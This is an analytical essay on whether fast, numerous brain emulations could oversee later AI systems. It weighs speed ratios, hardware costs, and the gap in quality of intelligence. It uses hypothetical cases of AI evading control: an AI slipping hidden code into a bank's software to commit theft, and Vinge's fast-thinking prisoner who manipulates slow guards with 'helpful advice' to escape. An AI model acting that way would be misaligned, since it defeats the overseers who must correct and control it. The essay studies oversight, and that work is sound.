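# Could a society of brain emulations help humans control later AI systems?

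## What brain emulations are and why they were proposed as supervisors of AI

A brain emulation, also called an em or an upload, is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Brain emulations are discussed in the study of AI risk because, between 2009 and 2014, a handful of researchers developed the idea that emulated people, running in many copies on fast computers, might control later and more capable AI systems better than biological people could.

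### From a brain to a program

Most later writers use the account of brain emulation in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report written at Oxford after a 2007 workshop with neuroscientists and computing experts. The report describes three steps: scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its cells and connections, and run the model on suitable hardware.

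Scanning has to record how some 86 billion neurons connect. Current methods detailed enough to do this destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

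Modelling captures how a cell responds to incoming signals and how its connections change with use, which a picture of the cell can't show. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists four things that any workable model would need: the wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and the rewiring that this activity causes. No existing model has all four.

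To run the model, a computer updates every cell from one moment to the next. It also has to provide a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic, so the emulated person can see, hear, speak and act.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. Their working hypothesis is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, and of the local rules by which each part changes state, would be enough. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the result as a copy of biological intelligence made "without necessarily understanding it". Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it an open problem which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

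Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation more strictly than simulation. A brain in state x(t) at time t, with inputs I, changes by some rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces behaviour O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and rule of change F. It simulates the brain if it produces the same behaviour, within some tolerance, from the same starting point and inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, once each state of the model has been paired with one state of the brain. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so small differences grow and the match cannot stay exact. A realistic standard is that the emulation does what the original person might well have done.

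Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for supervision because overseeing a new kind of AI involves situations that no record of the person covers, and an imitation is likely to fail in them.

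### What a mind gains by being software

Once a person exists as a program, anyone with enough hardware can copy that person. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson describes training one emulation, or "em", for a job and then copying it a million times. The copies start with the same skills and memories, then diverge as their experiences differ.

An operator can also save an emulation and restore it later. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (2011), gave the example of people who save a copy of themselves at a moment of peak productivity and reboot from it when their mood changes. Restoration also allows unusually careful testing, because an examiner can repeat a trial on a copy that was saved beforehand and has no memory of the first attempt. Salamon noted, half in jest, that "Big Brother" could use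 restoration to keep a person's goals from changing.

An emulation runs as fast as its hardware allows, and the faster it runs, the more subjective time, or time as it experiences it, passes in each calendar year. At 1,000 times human speed, it experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year and about six weeks in one hour. Speed does not change the quality of its intelligence, meaning how well it thinks in a given amount of subjective time. An emulated accountant running at that speed could finish a year's audit in a morning, but would be no more skilled at accounting.

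Researchers could also edit an emulation's brain to try to make it cleverer or more diligent, but Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". An unedited emulation, called a baseline emulation, differs from the original person only in its speed, its surroundings and the fact that it can be copied. The case for emulations as supervisors is clearest for baseline emulations, because people already know their character.

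### The AI to be supervised

The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, or more. An emulation would also be a machine with general abilities, so the literature uses the term "de novo AI" for AI that developers design or train without copying a particular brain. The language models behind today's chatbots are de novo AI because, although they learn from enormous quantities of human writing, they don't copy any individual's brain.

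Neuromorphic AI lies in between. It borrows working principles from the brain without reproducing any particular person, so it might think somewhat as people do without having anyone's character or loyalties. It matters to the proposal because it is a likely by-product of work on emulation. Researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole one, and that partial understanding may be enough to build a brain-like AI first. Bostrom raised this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, records the conclusion that arriving at neuromorphic AI this way would probably be bad.

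Control is the ability to notice what an AI does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Suppose an AI that maintains a bank's software adds a few lines of code that nobody asked for. Its overseers have to notice the lines, work out whether they are a harmless shortcut or a hidden way in, and remove them before anyone can use them. Overseers who misread the change, or understand it a week too late, have no control over the AI.

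Control in this sense happens while the AI is running. Hanson distinguished it from "pre-provable" control, in which designers prove, before switching an AI on, that it will behave. If designers could reliably do that, supervisors of any kind would be much less necessary.

### Where the proposal came from

The earliest sign of support is an informal poll of participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospects of advanced AI. In the abstract of the 2011 talk *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the "vast majority" thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI, but gives neither a count nor the wording of the question. The participants had chosen to attend an event on this subject, so the poll is evidence of opinion in a small circle but little evidence that the opinion was right. The poll was also not specifically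 about supervision, and people can think emulations are a safer first step for many reasons.

Salamon's talk at AGI-11, a 2011 conference, gave some reasons. It was joint work with Carl Shulman, and both were then on the staff of the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract describes three ways emulations could make later AGI safer. First, existing knowledge of human psychology would help people choose whom to emulate and design institutions for the emulations. Second, emulations running fast and in many copies would find it easier to monitor later, less humanlike systems. Third, fast emulations would have more time to think relative to the computing power available, which would favour AI designs that researchers understand over designs that work by brute force. The proposal to use emulations as supervisors grows out of the second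 point.

Salamon and Shulman regarded a world of emulations as a temporary stage. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it sooner. The world would then go through two transitions, first to emulations and then to de novo AI that surpasses them. Salamon listed four reasons why AGI might change the world unusually fast. It can be copied, it can move to faster hardware, many copies of one mind can coordinate easily, and it can improve its own design. The first three also apply to emulations. Only self-improvement clearly favours de novo AI, because the brain, which Salamon compared to "spaghetti code", was not designed to be easy to modify. Emulated people would therefore enter the second transition with most of the advantages that make AGI alarming to biological people. Salamon thought the world's chances were "probably better" with emulations than without them,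 and was least sure whether anyone could make emulations come first.

Hanson argued in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011) that if nobody can prove in advance that an AI is controllable, then control on the fly works better when the controllers are "many and fast relative to the controlled AI". Ems (brain emulations) can be far more numerous and far faster than biological people, which is a reason to hurry their development. This was one of seven considerations in the post, and Hanson gave it little weight because he thought it unlikely that a single machine would suddenly take over the world. He favoured hurrying some of the necessary technologies mainly because a richer civilisation is harder to extinguish, and because the arrival of ems would cause less upheaval if computing power were the last of these technologies to mature.

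Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider readership in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expected the second transition, from emulations to de novo AI, to be less explosive if emulations came first, because they would already be numerous and fast relative to the new AI. He also thought control would probably be easier when the cognitive differences between the controllers and the AI are smaller. But this path involves two dangerous transitions instead of one. He thought the first would probably be safer than an immediate leap to de novo AI, but that it was unclear whether emulations would lower the total risk. He also doubted that human nature is a desirable template.

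The people who first proposed brain emulations as supervisors of AI did so tentatively. Each treated the idea as one consideration among several, and none worked out in detail how the emulations would do the job.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Emulations run on the same kinds of hardware as AI.
2. Faster hardware therefore speeds up emulations as well as AI, so AI has no speed advantage over them.
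3. A smaller gap between the overseers and the AI makes the AI easier to control.
4. Emulations side with humans.
5. Emulations exist in time, either before advanced AI or soon enough to face its later generations.

If all five hold, a society of emulations could control later AI better than biological people could, but they might still not control it well enough. The comparison also depends on what help biological people have. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, counts people equipped with AI tools among the alternatives that emulations would have to outperform.

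The word "gap" covers both speed and quality of intelligence, but shared hardware affects only speed. The main objection to the proposal is therefore that an emulation is still a human mind and may be far less intelligent than the AI it supervises, however fast it runs.

If emulations were slower than hoped, or arrived late, people would lose a benefit they had counted on. A failure of the loyalty premise would also create a new danger, because fast and numerous emulations that did not side with humans would be a second kind of powerful machine mind to worry about, alongside AI.

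Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts an emulation of a human brain a few decades away. The case for emulated supervisors is therefore about what emulated people could do if they existed while advanced AI could still be controlled.

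## Why shared hardware cancels AI's speed advantage, and what it leaves

New generations of chips make programs run faster but don't make biological people think faster. When people alone supervise AI, better hardware therefore makes their task harder, even if the AI's software doesn't change. An emulation is also a program, so it would speed up on the same chips. The difference in speed between an emulated overseer and an AI would then depend on how much computation each needs for a given amount of thought, and present evidence suggests that emulations need a lot of it.

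### The argument in its original form

In the 2011 talk, Salamon made the point with a joke credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The worry is that faster computers will let less and less able people carry out dangerous projects. Uploads would speed up whenever computers did, so Salamon thought the law would no longer apply to them and that they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

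If a computer and an emulation both double in speed, the computer seems no faster to the emulation. But better algorithms also make dangerous projects easier, and faster chips for the emulations overseeing AI don't offset that.

In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson says that controlling an AI on the fly calls for controllers who are many and fast relative to the AI, but he compares ems only with humans. That comparison is a sound reason to prefer emulated overseers to biological ones, though it doesn't show that emulated overseers would be fast relative to the AI.

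Hanson also weakly favoured delaying the computing technology that ems need, so that it would mature last. The first ems would then run slowly, because hardware would be barely sufficient for them. The same scarcity would slow the AI too, so it would reduce the ems' value as controllers less than it first appears. A little algebra shows how far the two effects cancel.

### The speed ratio

Suppose that a computer performs r operations a second, and that a mind i needs c_i operations for each second of subjective time. Its speed, in subjective seconds per calendar second, is

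s_i = r / c_i.

Whether an AI experiences time at all is unclear, so for the AI let a subjective second mean as much thinking as a person does in one second. A biological human has a speed of 1 by definition. The AI's speed relative to that human is therefore r / c_AI, which grows in proportion to r. Its speed relative to an emulation on equal hardware is

(r / c_AI) / (r / c_em) = c_em / c_AI.

The hardware term r has dropped out.

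In an example with made-up numbers, an emulation needs 10^18 operations per subjective second and an AI needs 10^15. Each runs first on a machine that performs 10^21 operations a second, then on one ten times faster.

| Operations per second | Emulation's speed | AI's speed | AI's lead over a human | AI's lead over the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
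| 10^22 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The human's disadvantage rises from a million to ten million, while the emulation's stays at a thousand.

Suppose that the AI maintaining a bank's software needs one subjective day to turn a hidden flaw into a theft. On the slower machine, that day lasts 0.086 seconds, too short for any human to react, but an emulated overseer has 86 subjective seconds. On the faster machine, the AI's day lasts less than 9 milliseconds, and the emulation still has 86 seconds. That is very little time to understand a bank fraud, but faster hardware doesn't reduce it.

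Shared hardware thus stops the AI's lead from growing. It makes the two equally fast only if c_em and c_AI are equal, so the claim that AI would have no speed advantage over emulations is too strong. The algebra also doesn't determine whether c_em or c_AI is larger. If an emulation needed less computation than the AI, the emulation would be faster.

Sudden software progress could leave emulated overseers behind AI in a way that sudden hardware progress would not. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists three ways in which AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent: a conceptual breakthrough could let them run on far less hardware, they could use fast computers to develop still faster ones, or they could begin to improve their own software at an increasing rate. Emulations would share in the gains from faster computers. But a breakthrough that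 let AI run on less hardware would lower c_AI without changing c_em, and so would much of what an AI achieved by rewriting itself.

### What an emulation costs to run

The computing power needed to run an emulation depends on how much biological detail it has to include, which nobody yet knows. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power by multiplying the number of things a model must track, the operations needed to update each one, and the number of updates per second. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units has about 10^13 connections. At one operation per update and 100 updates a second, it needs 10^15 operations a second. A model that tracks the chemistry inside each compartment of each neuron has about 10^18 quantities to update. At 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, it needs 10^25 operations a second.

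The table below gives their estimates for several levels of detail. The third column shows the lead an AI would have if it needed 10^15 operations per subjective second, the same illustrative figure as before. The last column shows how fast the emulation would run at 10^20 operations a second, which Zanichelli and colleagues give as the theoretical capacity of xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus cluster.

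| What the model tracks | Operations per subjective second | AI's lead | Emulation's speed on 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | none | 100,000 times human |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 | 100 times human |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million | 1/100 of human |
| Chemistry within each neuron | 10^25 | 10 billion | 1/100,000 of human |
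| Location and state of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^15 | 1/10 billion of human |

According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible estimates. The illustrative figure of 10^18 for an emulation is therefore at the low end of expert opinion at the time. At 10^25, the cluster would take more than a day to run one subjective second, so the overseer would be far slower than the biological people it was meant to replace.

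Later work has not settled the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and repeat the 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30. They also estimate the requirements for two simplified models of a human brain. One uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The other needs more computation because it divides each neuron into five compartments with realistic electrical behaviour. They estimate that either model would need a large cluster, but that systems like Colossus could run it.

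These figures are probably too low for a supervisor. Both cases leave out neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions), glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and the long-term changes in connections that store new memories. Without those changes, an emulated auditor could not remember in the afternoon what it had found that morning. Including all three would raise c_em, but nobody has measured by how much.

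An Asimov Press essay estimates that simulating a simple model neuron takes between one and ten million operations a second. A whole brain of 86 billion neurons would need roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, close to the 2008 figure for spiking neurons. The essay estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest neurons would need 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the chips for one very crude emulation would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

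The closest thing to a real test is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which Asimov Press also describes. Researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, so the run must have taken about ten hours. At that speed, a mind would take four months to live through a day. The team estimated the wiring from a coarse brain scan and gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of its real number of connections, so the simulation did not emulate any particular person's brain.

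Estimates of the computation needed are much lower for a mind that does what a brain does without copying one. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil estimated that an emulation would need 10^19 calculations a second, based on 10^16 events a second at the brain's connections and 1,000 calculations for each, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 survey of methods. He thought 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to match what every brain region accomplishes, because a model of a region's function can ignore most of its components. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also uses 10^16 operations a second as its unit of one brain, with a hundredfold spread in the estimates, but warns that this is a yardstick and not the computation an emulation would need.

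Kurzweil's two numbers differ by a factor of 1,000, the same as in the worked example. The factor measures how much more computation an emulation needs because it has to carry out the brain's own steps, while AI can reach the same result by any method its developers find.

### Memory and the uneven benefit of faster chips

Operation counts make emulations look easier to run than they are, because a brain model spends much of its time moving data. It has to hold the state of every connection in memory and pass signals between thousands of chips. The supercomputer El Capitan, for example, has about 5,400 terabytes of memory, but Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking-neuron model needs about 8,000. Zanichelli and colleagues put El Capitan's speed at 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, which would otherwise be enough to run the model faster than real time.

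Memory also improves more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that chips' peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which they read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they exchange data 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates compound to factors of about 240, 10 and 5. If arithmetic limited the AI and communication limited the emulation, a decade of this growth would widen the gap between them almost fiftyfold, and r would no longer cancel.

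That is an extreme case, since AI depends on memory and communication too, and hardware designers have taken this into account. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold; its index accounts for memory and communication between chips. Some of this improvement would help emulations, which also need memory and communication. But manufacturers are tuning their chips for AI workloads, and engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI across many chips, while neuroscientists have only recently begun to do the same for brain models. The cancellation holds only if an improvement speeds up both kinds of program by the same factor, and nobody in the chip market has much reason to ensure that.

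### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The other half of the ratio, the cost of running AI, is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost at which any AI could reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 1/750 of o3's cost, according to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

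AI can become cheaper because hardware does, which would also make emulations cheaper, or because its software needs less hardware. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI's price has fallen six times as fast as that of computing. Taken as a comparison of exponential rates, this means that computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, leaving an annual factor of more than eight for everything else. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series ends in 2001, and sellers' profit margins also affect prices, so this split is rough. But even if chips had become three times cheaper every year, more than a fourfold annual fall would remain, presumably due in large part to a fall in c_AI.

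Whether the trend will last is less certain. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind these figures, puts the average fall since 2023 at about 47% a quarter. According to Yeniçağ, the decline starts at 66% a quarter, or roughly 75-fold a year, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years, or roughly fivefold a year. The estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

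Even a modest figure is enough to matter. Suppose c_AI falls fourfold a year while c_em stays constant. In the worked example, the AI's lead over the emulation grows from 1,000-fold to 64,000-fold in three years, and the overseer of the bank's software has a little over one second instead of 86.

The calculation holds the AI's ability constant, but developers tend to use part of each saving to make AI think longer or better. The newest system may therefore use far more computation than last year's system on the same task. An emulation would then fall behind less in speed, but it would face a more intelligent AI.

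### Whether emulations could get cheaper as fast

Developers can reduce the computation an AI needs by shrinking the model, shortening its reasoning or replacing its design, and they count the change as a success if the AI still scores as well on tests. The makers of a baseline emulation have much less freedom, because the program must keep following the same rules as the original brain. They can look for ways to carry out the same steps with less computation, or learn that some steps are unnecessary.

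If experiments showed that an emulation could model spiking neurons and leave out the electrical detail inside each cell without changing behaviour, the estimate for emulating a brain would drop from 10^22 operations to 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow for "drastic improvements" from algorithmic shortcuts, and for several orders of magnitude from cheap special-purpose chips.

Most brain simulations update every neuron and connection about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened there. An existing shortcut, event-driven simulation, updates them only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the computation by a factor of 100 or more, even with fairly detailed neurons, because connections account for most of the computation. The reduction is smaller in dense networks where many neurons fire at once, and some neuron models are hard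 to adapt to the method. Few tools that run on modern AI chips support it.

Intel's Hala Point machine, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, is built for event-driven work, and Hanson expects emulations to run on hardware specialised for them. Such hardware could greatly lower their cost, but it would also weaken the argument from shared hardware, because emulations would no longer speed up automatically whenever AI chips improved. They would depend on a separate industry with fewer customers to fund its research.

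Savings of this kind are also mostly one-off. Once engineers have removed the idle updates and the irrelevant biology, only the computation that makes the emulation behave like that person remains. Hanson assumes that people won't understand brains well enough to make more than a limited set of useful tweaks to an emulation. The makers could go further by replacing whole brain regions with programs that do the same job, as Kurzweil assumes for his lower figure. But each replacement would make the result less clearly an emulation of a known person, and the people relying on its character would have to test it again. Emulation costs could fall as steeply as AI's for a few years, but it's hard to see how baseline emulations could keep pace indefinitely.

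### Moravec's diver among dolphins

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec gives a further reason to expect uploads to do badly beside minds native to computers. He imagines a network where AI programs and uploaded humans trade their work for memory and computing time. The AIs handle data directly, while an uploaded human needs a simulated body and has to perceive everything in some quasi-physical form, with other programs appearing as animals and accounting entries as gold coins. Moravec compares the uploaded human to a diver in a heavy suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins".

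The objection involves two computing demands of different sizes. The first is simulating the body and its surroundings, which Moravec thought might take up a thousand times as much storage as the brain itself. The processing demand, at least, seems small. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate around 10^14 operations a second for a full body and several times that for a convincing environment, which together is less than a thousandth of what even a spiking-neuron emulation needs.

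Translation is the more serious cost. A chess program works on a compact description of the position and never sees a board. An emulated programmer checking an AI's code would read it as text on a virtual screen, line by line, and rebuild in its head a structure that the AI may hold ready-made. This adds to the number of subjective seconds the job takes, which the speed ratio ignores. If a job takes mind i a total of n_i subjective seconds, it is finished after n_i × c_i / r calendar seconds, and the AI's lead on that job becomes

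(n_em × c_em) / (n_AI × c_AI).

Hardware speed still cancels out of the comparison, but the emulation now has two possible disadvantages, and their effects multiply. Moravec gives no figure for the second, which would vary greatly with the job. Good software tools would reduce it for emulated programmers, as they already do for biological ones.

Moravec thought that economic pressure would make uploads shed their handicaps. They would first drop the body and keep only the sensations they notice, then buy faster mental processes from the AIs, and end up as minds that nobody could call human. Minds do face this pressure in a free market where each pays for its own computing, but overseers need not live in one. A government or an AI company could pay for their hardware as a safety measure, and emulations with a budget could afford to stay slow and human. But they would still be slow, and a subsidy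 can only buy them more hardware.

### Brain-like computation away from its own medium

An argument from the philosophy of neuroscience suggests that c_em may lie towards the top of its range. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description of it accounts for its behaviour and people can feasibly run that description on a quite different material. Digital programs meet this standard because engineers designed them to. Evolution had no such constraint and could save energy and material by using whatever the cells happened to do well.

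The main example is chemistry. A nerve impulse usually ends by releasing a chemical at a connection, and the effect depends on the shapes and binding properties of particular proteins. A digital computer has to calculate the molecular interactions that happen physically in the brain, and Chirimuuta concludes that such processes can't move to another medium without drastically increasing the resources they need. The paper quotes a comparison between the brain, which uses about 17 watts, and a large computing cluster, which uses about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much.

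Comparing watts provides only weak evidence about emulation, because the cluster isn't emulating a brain. The argument also doesn't establish how much of the chemistry matters to behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model could tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own noise. If most molecular detail is lost in that noise, an emulation could leave it out. Nobody will know until researchers emulate smaller brains and check what they can omit.

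Chirimuuta also concludes that human-like AGI is unlikely without living tissue or some new kind of computing. But the AI systems that humans need to control may not be human-like. Ordinary chips already answer PhD-level science questions for a fraction of a cent, using methods that owe little to the chemistry of neurons. If brain-like computation takes a lot of computing power on silicon, emulations would need that power but an AI that isn't brain-like would not. This is potentially the most damaging objection to the speed argument, because emulations could need more computing power than the AI by ten orders of magnitude or more.

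### Serial steps and signal delay

The formula r / c_i assumes that any amount of computing power can go into speeding up a single mind, but in practice some steps have to wait for others to finish. An emulation's work can be split across many processors up to a point, because neurons operate in parallel. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed up to at least about a million times human speed. By that estimate, an operator could run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 emulations at human speed for the same money.

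Past some point, adding chips lets you run more copies of a mind but doesn't make any copy faster. Let d_i be the number of steps that must run one after another in each subjective second of mind i, and let τ be the time the hardware takes per step. Mind i can then run no faster than 1 / (d_i × τ). The AI's top speed relative to the emulation's is therefore d_em / d_AI. Faster circuits shorten τ for both minds, so τ cancels out of the ratio, just as r did.

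The electrical models in Sandberg and Bostrom's table take 10,000 steps per subjective second. At 1,000 times human speed, each step has to finish within 100 nanoseconds, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Chips that must exchange results at every step therefore have to be in the same building. At a million times human speed, they would have to be within three centimetres of each other. Signals between distant regions of a real brain take milliseconds to arrive, so chips emulating those regions could exchange results less often and be at least ten times farther apart.

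AI also has serial steps. A language model works through its layers in order and produces its text piece by piece. Its developers can choose a design with fewer steps, whereas an emulation takes its sequence of steps from the brain. Still, a serial limit on the AI is one of the few conditions under which more hardware would help the overseers catch up. If the AI in the worked example could not exceed 100,000 times human speed, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be 100 times slower, and extra chips would speed up only the emulation.

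Faster chips cannot shorten the time a signal needs to cross a distance. Moravec observed that faster minds experience more subjective time while a message is in transit, so places seem further apart to them. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable lag. They could not effectively supervise an AI across an ocean, because a signal takes at least 40 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres and back. That is 40 subjective seconds for these emulations and 11 subjective hours for an AI running at a million times human speed. The overseers would have to run near the AI, preferably in the same data centre.

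Biological humans are the slowest part of the oversight process. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed asks a human for permission and the answer takes ten minutes, the emulation waits about a week of subjective time. To make use of their speed, emulated overseers would need the authority to stop an AI first and explain why afterwards.

### Who gets the hardware

All of this assumes that the overseers' computers are as good as the AI's. If the emulation runs on hardware of speed r_em and the AI on hardware of speed r_AI, the AI's lead is

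(r_AI / r_em) × (c_em / c_AI).

Differences in access are already large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Emulations running at Horinger and watching an AI at Colossus 2 would be about 14 times further behind than if both had equal computing capacity. With the illustrative figures, the AI's speed advantage would grow from 1,000 times to 14,000 times.

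People could reserve the best machines for supervision, but making up for a large difference in hardware requirements would take an extraordinary commitment. If an emulation needs 1,000 times as much hardware as an AI, and spends one second reviewing each second of the AI's thinking, then reviewing just a thousandth of that thinking would take as much hardware as the AI itself uses. Reviewing all of it would take 1,000 times as much. The owners of that hardware could earn money by running more AI on it instead.

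The overseers would also have to keep buying hardware. Epoch AI reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. If an AI's hardware grew at that pace while its overseers kept their original machines, the AI's lead would grow 64-fold in three years, even if its software didn't improve.

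## The objection that emulations may be far less intelligent than AGI

Suppose the overseers have enough hardware to run as fast as the AI. The AI that maintains the bank's software still needs one subjective day to turn a hidden flaw into a theft, so an emulated overseer also has a day to find the flaw. But if the flaw is too subtle for any human programmer to recognise, the overseer will miss it at any speed.

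### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence, such as an emulation on fast hardware, can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", by at least the margin between humans and chimpanzees.

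A society of baseline emulations could be very fast and very large, but each member would think only as well as the person it came from. AI could be superior in speed, numbers and quality of thought. Bostrom considers quality the most capable form of superintelligence, if only "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that speed and numbers can't solve in practice. Such problems would have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately.

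Bostrom thinks a loosely organised crowd could not solve some of these problems, but that a speed superintelligence "perhaps" could. He also points out that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. Fast emulations might therefore create a mind of higher quality, but they would then have another powerful mind to supervise.

### Vinge's dog

Two decades earlier, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had distinguished the speed of thought from its quality in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge calls this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running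 faster. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, greatly sped up, would ever reach human insight, even after "a thousand years of doggy living".

The essay supports arguments both for and against emulated overseers. The prisoner in the house escapes only by thinking faster than the guards, and emulations could be guards who think just as fast, with time to study each piece of advice before acting on it. But if the prisoner is to the guards as a human is to a dog, they could study the advice for a thousand years and still not see how it would free the prisoner.

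Vinge doesn't answer his question about the dog, and nobody has run the experiment, so it is an appeal to intuition. It may also be a poor guide to what extra time would do for a human. A dog can't write anything down or read what other dogs have concluded, so it would probably make little progress between its tenth year and its thousandth. An emulated programmer could spend a thousand years taking notes and learning mathematics that other people had invented.

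How much this helps depends on why humans are more capable than other animals. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 27*, one commenter attributes most of the apparent gap between adult elephants and adult humans to culture and education. If that is right, an emulation with a good library might keep improving for a very long time. Bostrom gives evidence that brains matter a great deal. Many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, while chimpanzees and dolphins fail to develop many of them even after intensive training by humans. This suggests that some minds cannot use the knowledge around them, however much time they have. Nobody knows whether humans would be similarly unable to use an advanced AI's ideas.

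Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. People might rewire emulations too, but the results would no longer be baseline emulations.

### What a baseline emulation cannot change

According to Bostrom, human working memory holds only four or five items. Digital minds could have much larger working memories, and might immediately grasp relationships that people have to work through laboriously. A fast emulation would still have to do that work, but in less calendar time. Whether the extra speed is enough depends on how quickly the work grows as problems become more complex.

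Suppose a flaw appears only when a certain combination of software components is active, and the overseer doesn't know which combination. With 8 components, there are 256 combinations to check. At one subjective second per check, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed finishes in about a quarter of a second. With 40 components, there are about a trillion combinations, and the same emulation needs 35 years. An AI that understood how the components interact might have to check only a few. Real programmers don't search this blindly, but the example shows how a constant gain in speed can make up for missing insight on a small problem and be far too little on a larger one.

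A baseline emulation can't use extra hardware to think better. More chips let it run faster, or let its operator run more copies, but its brain keeps the same number of neurons. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) suggests that additional parallel hardware could give a digital mind something like a larger working memory, so that it could follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in a decision. Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. Size is clearly not the only factor, because elephants and whales have larger brains than people do. But developers can change both the size and the design of an AI, while both are fixed in a baseline emulation.

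The freedom to redesign could matter especially for supervision. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", a part of a mind that would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue cup as blue under both yellow and red light. A mind with a codic cortex would recognise just as directly that two very differently written programs are the same procedure. An emulated programmer would have to work this out by reasoning or rely on a software tool.

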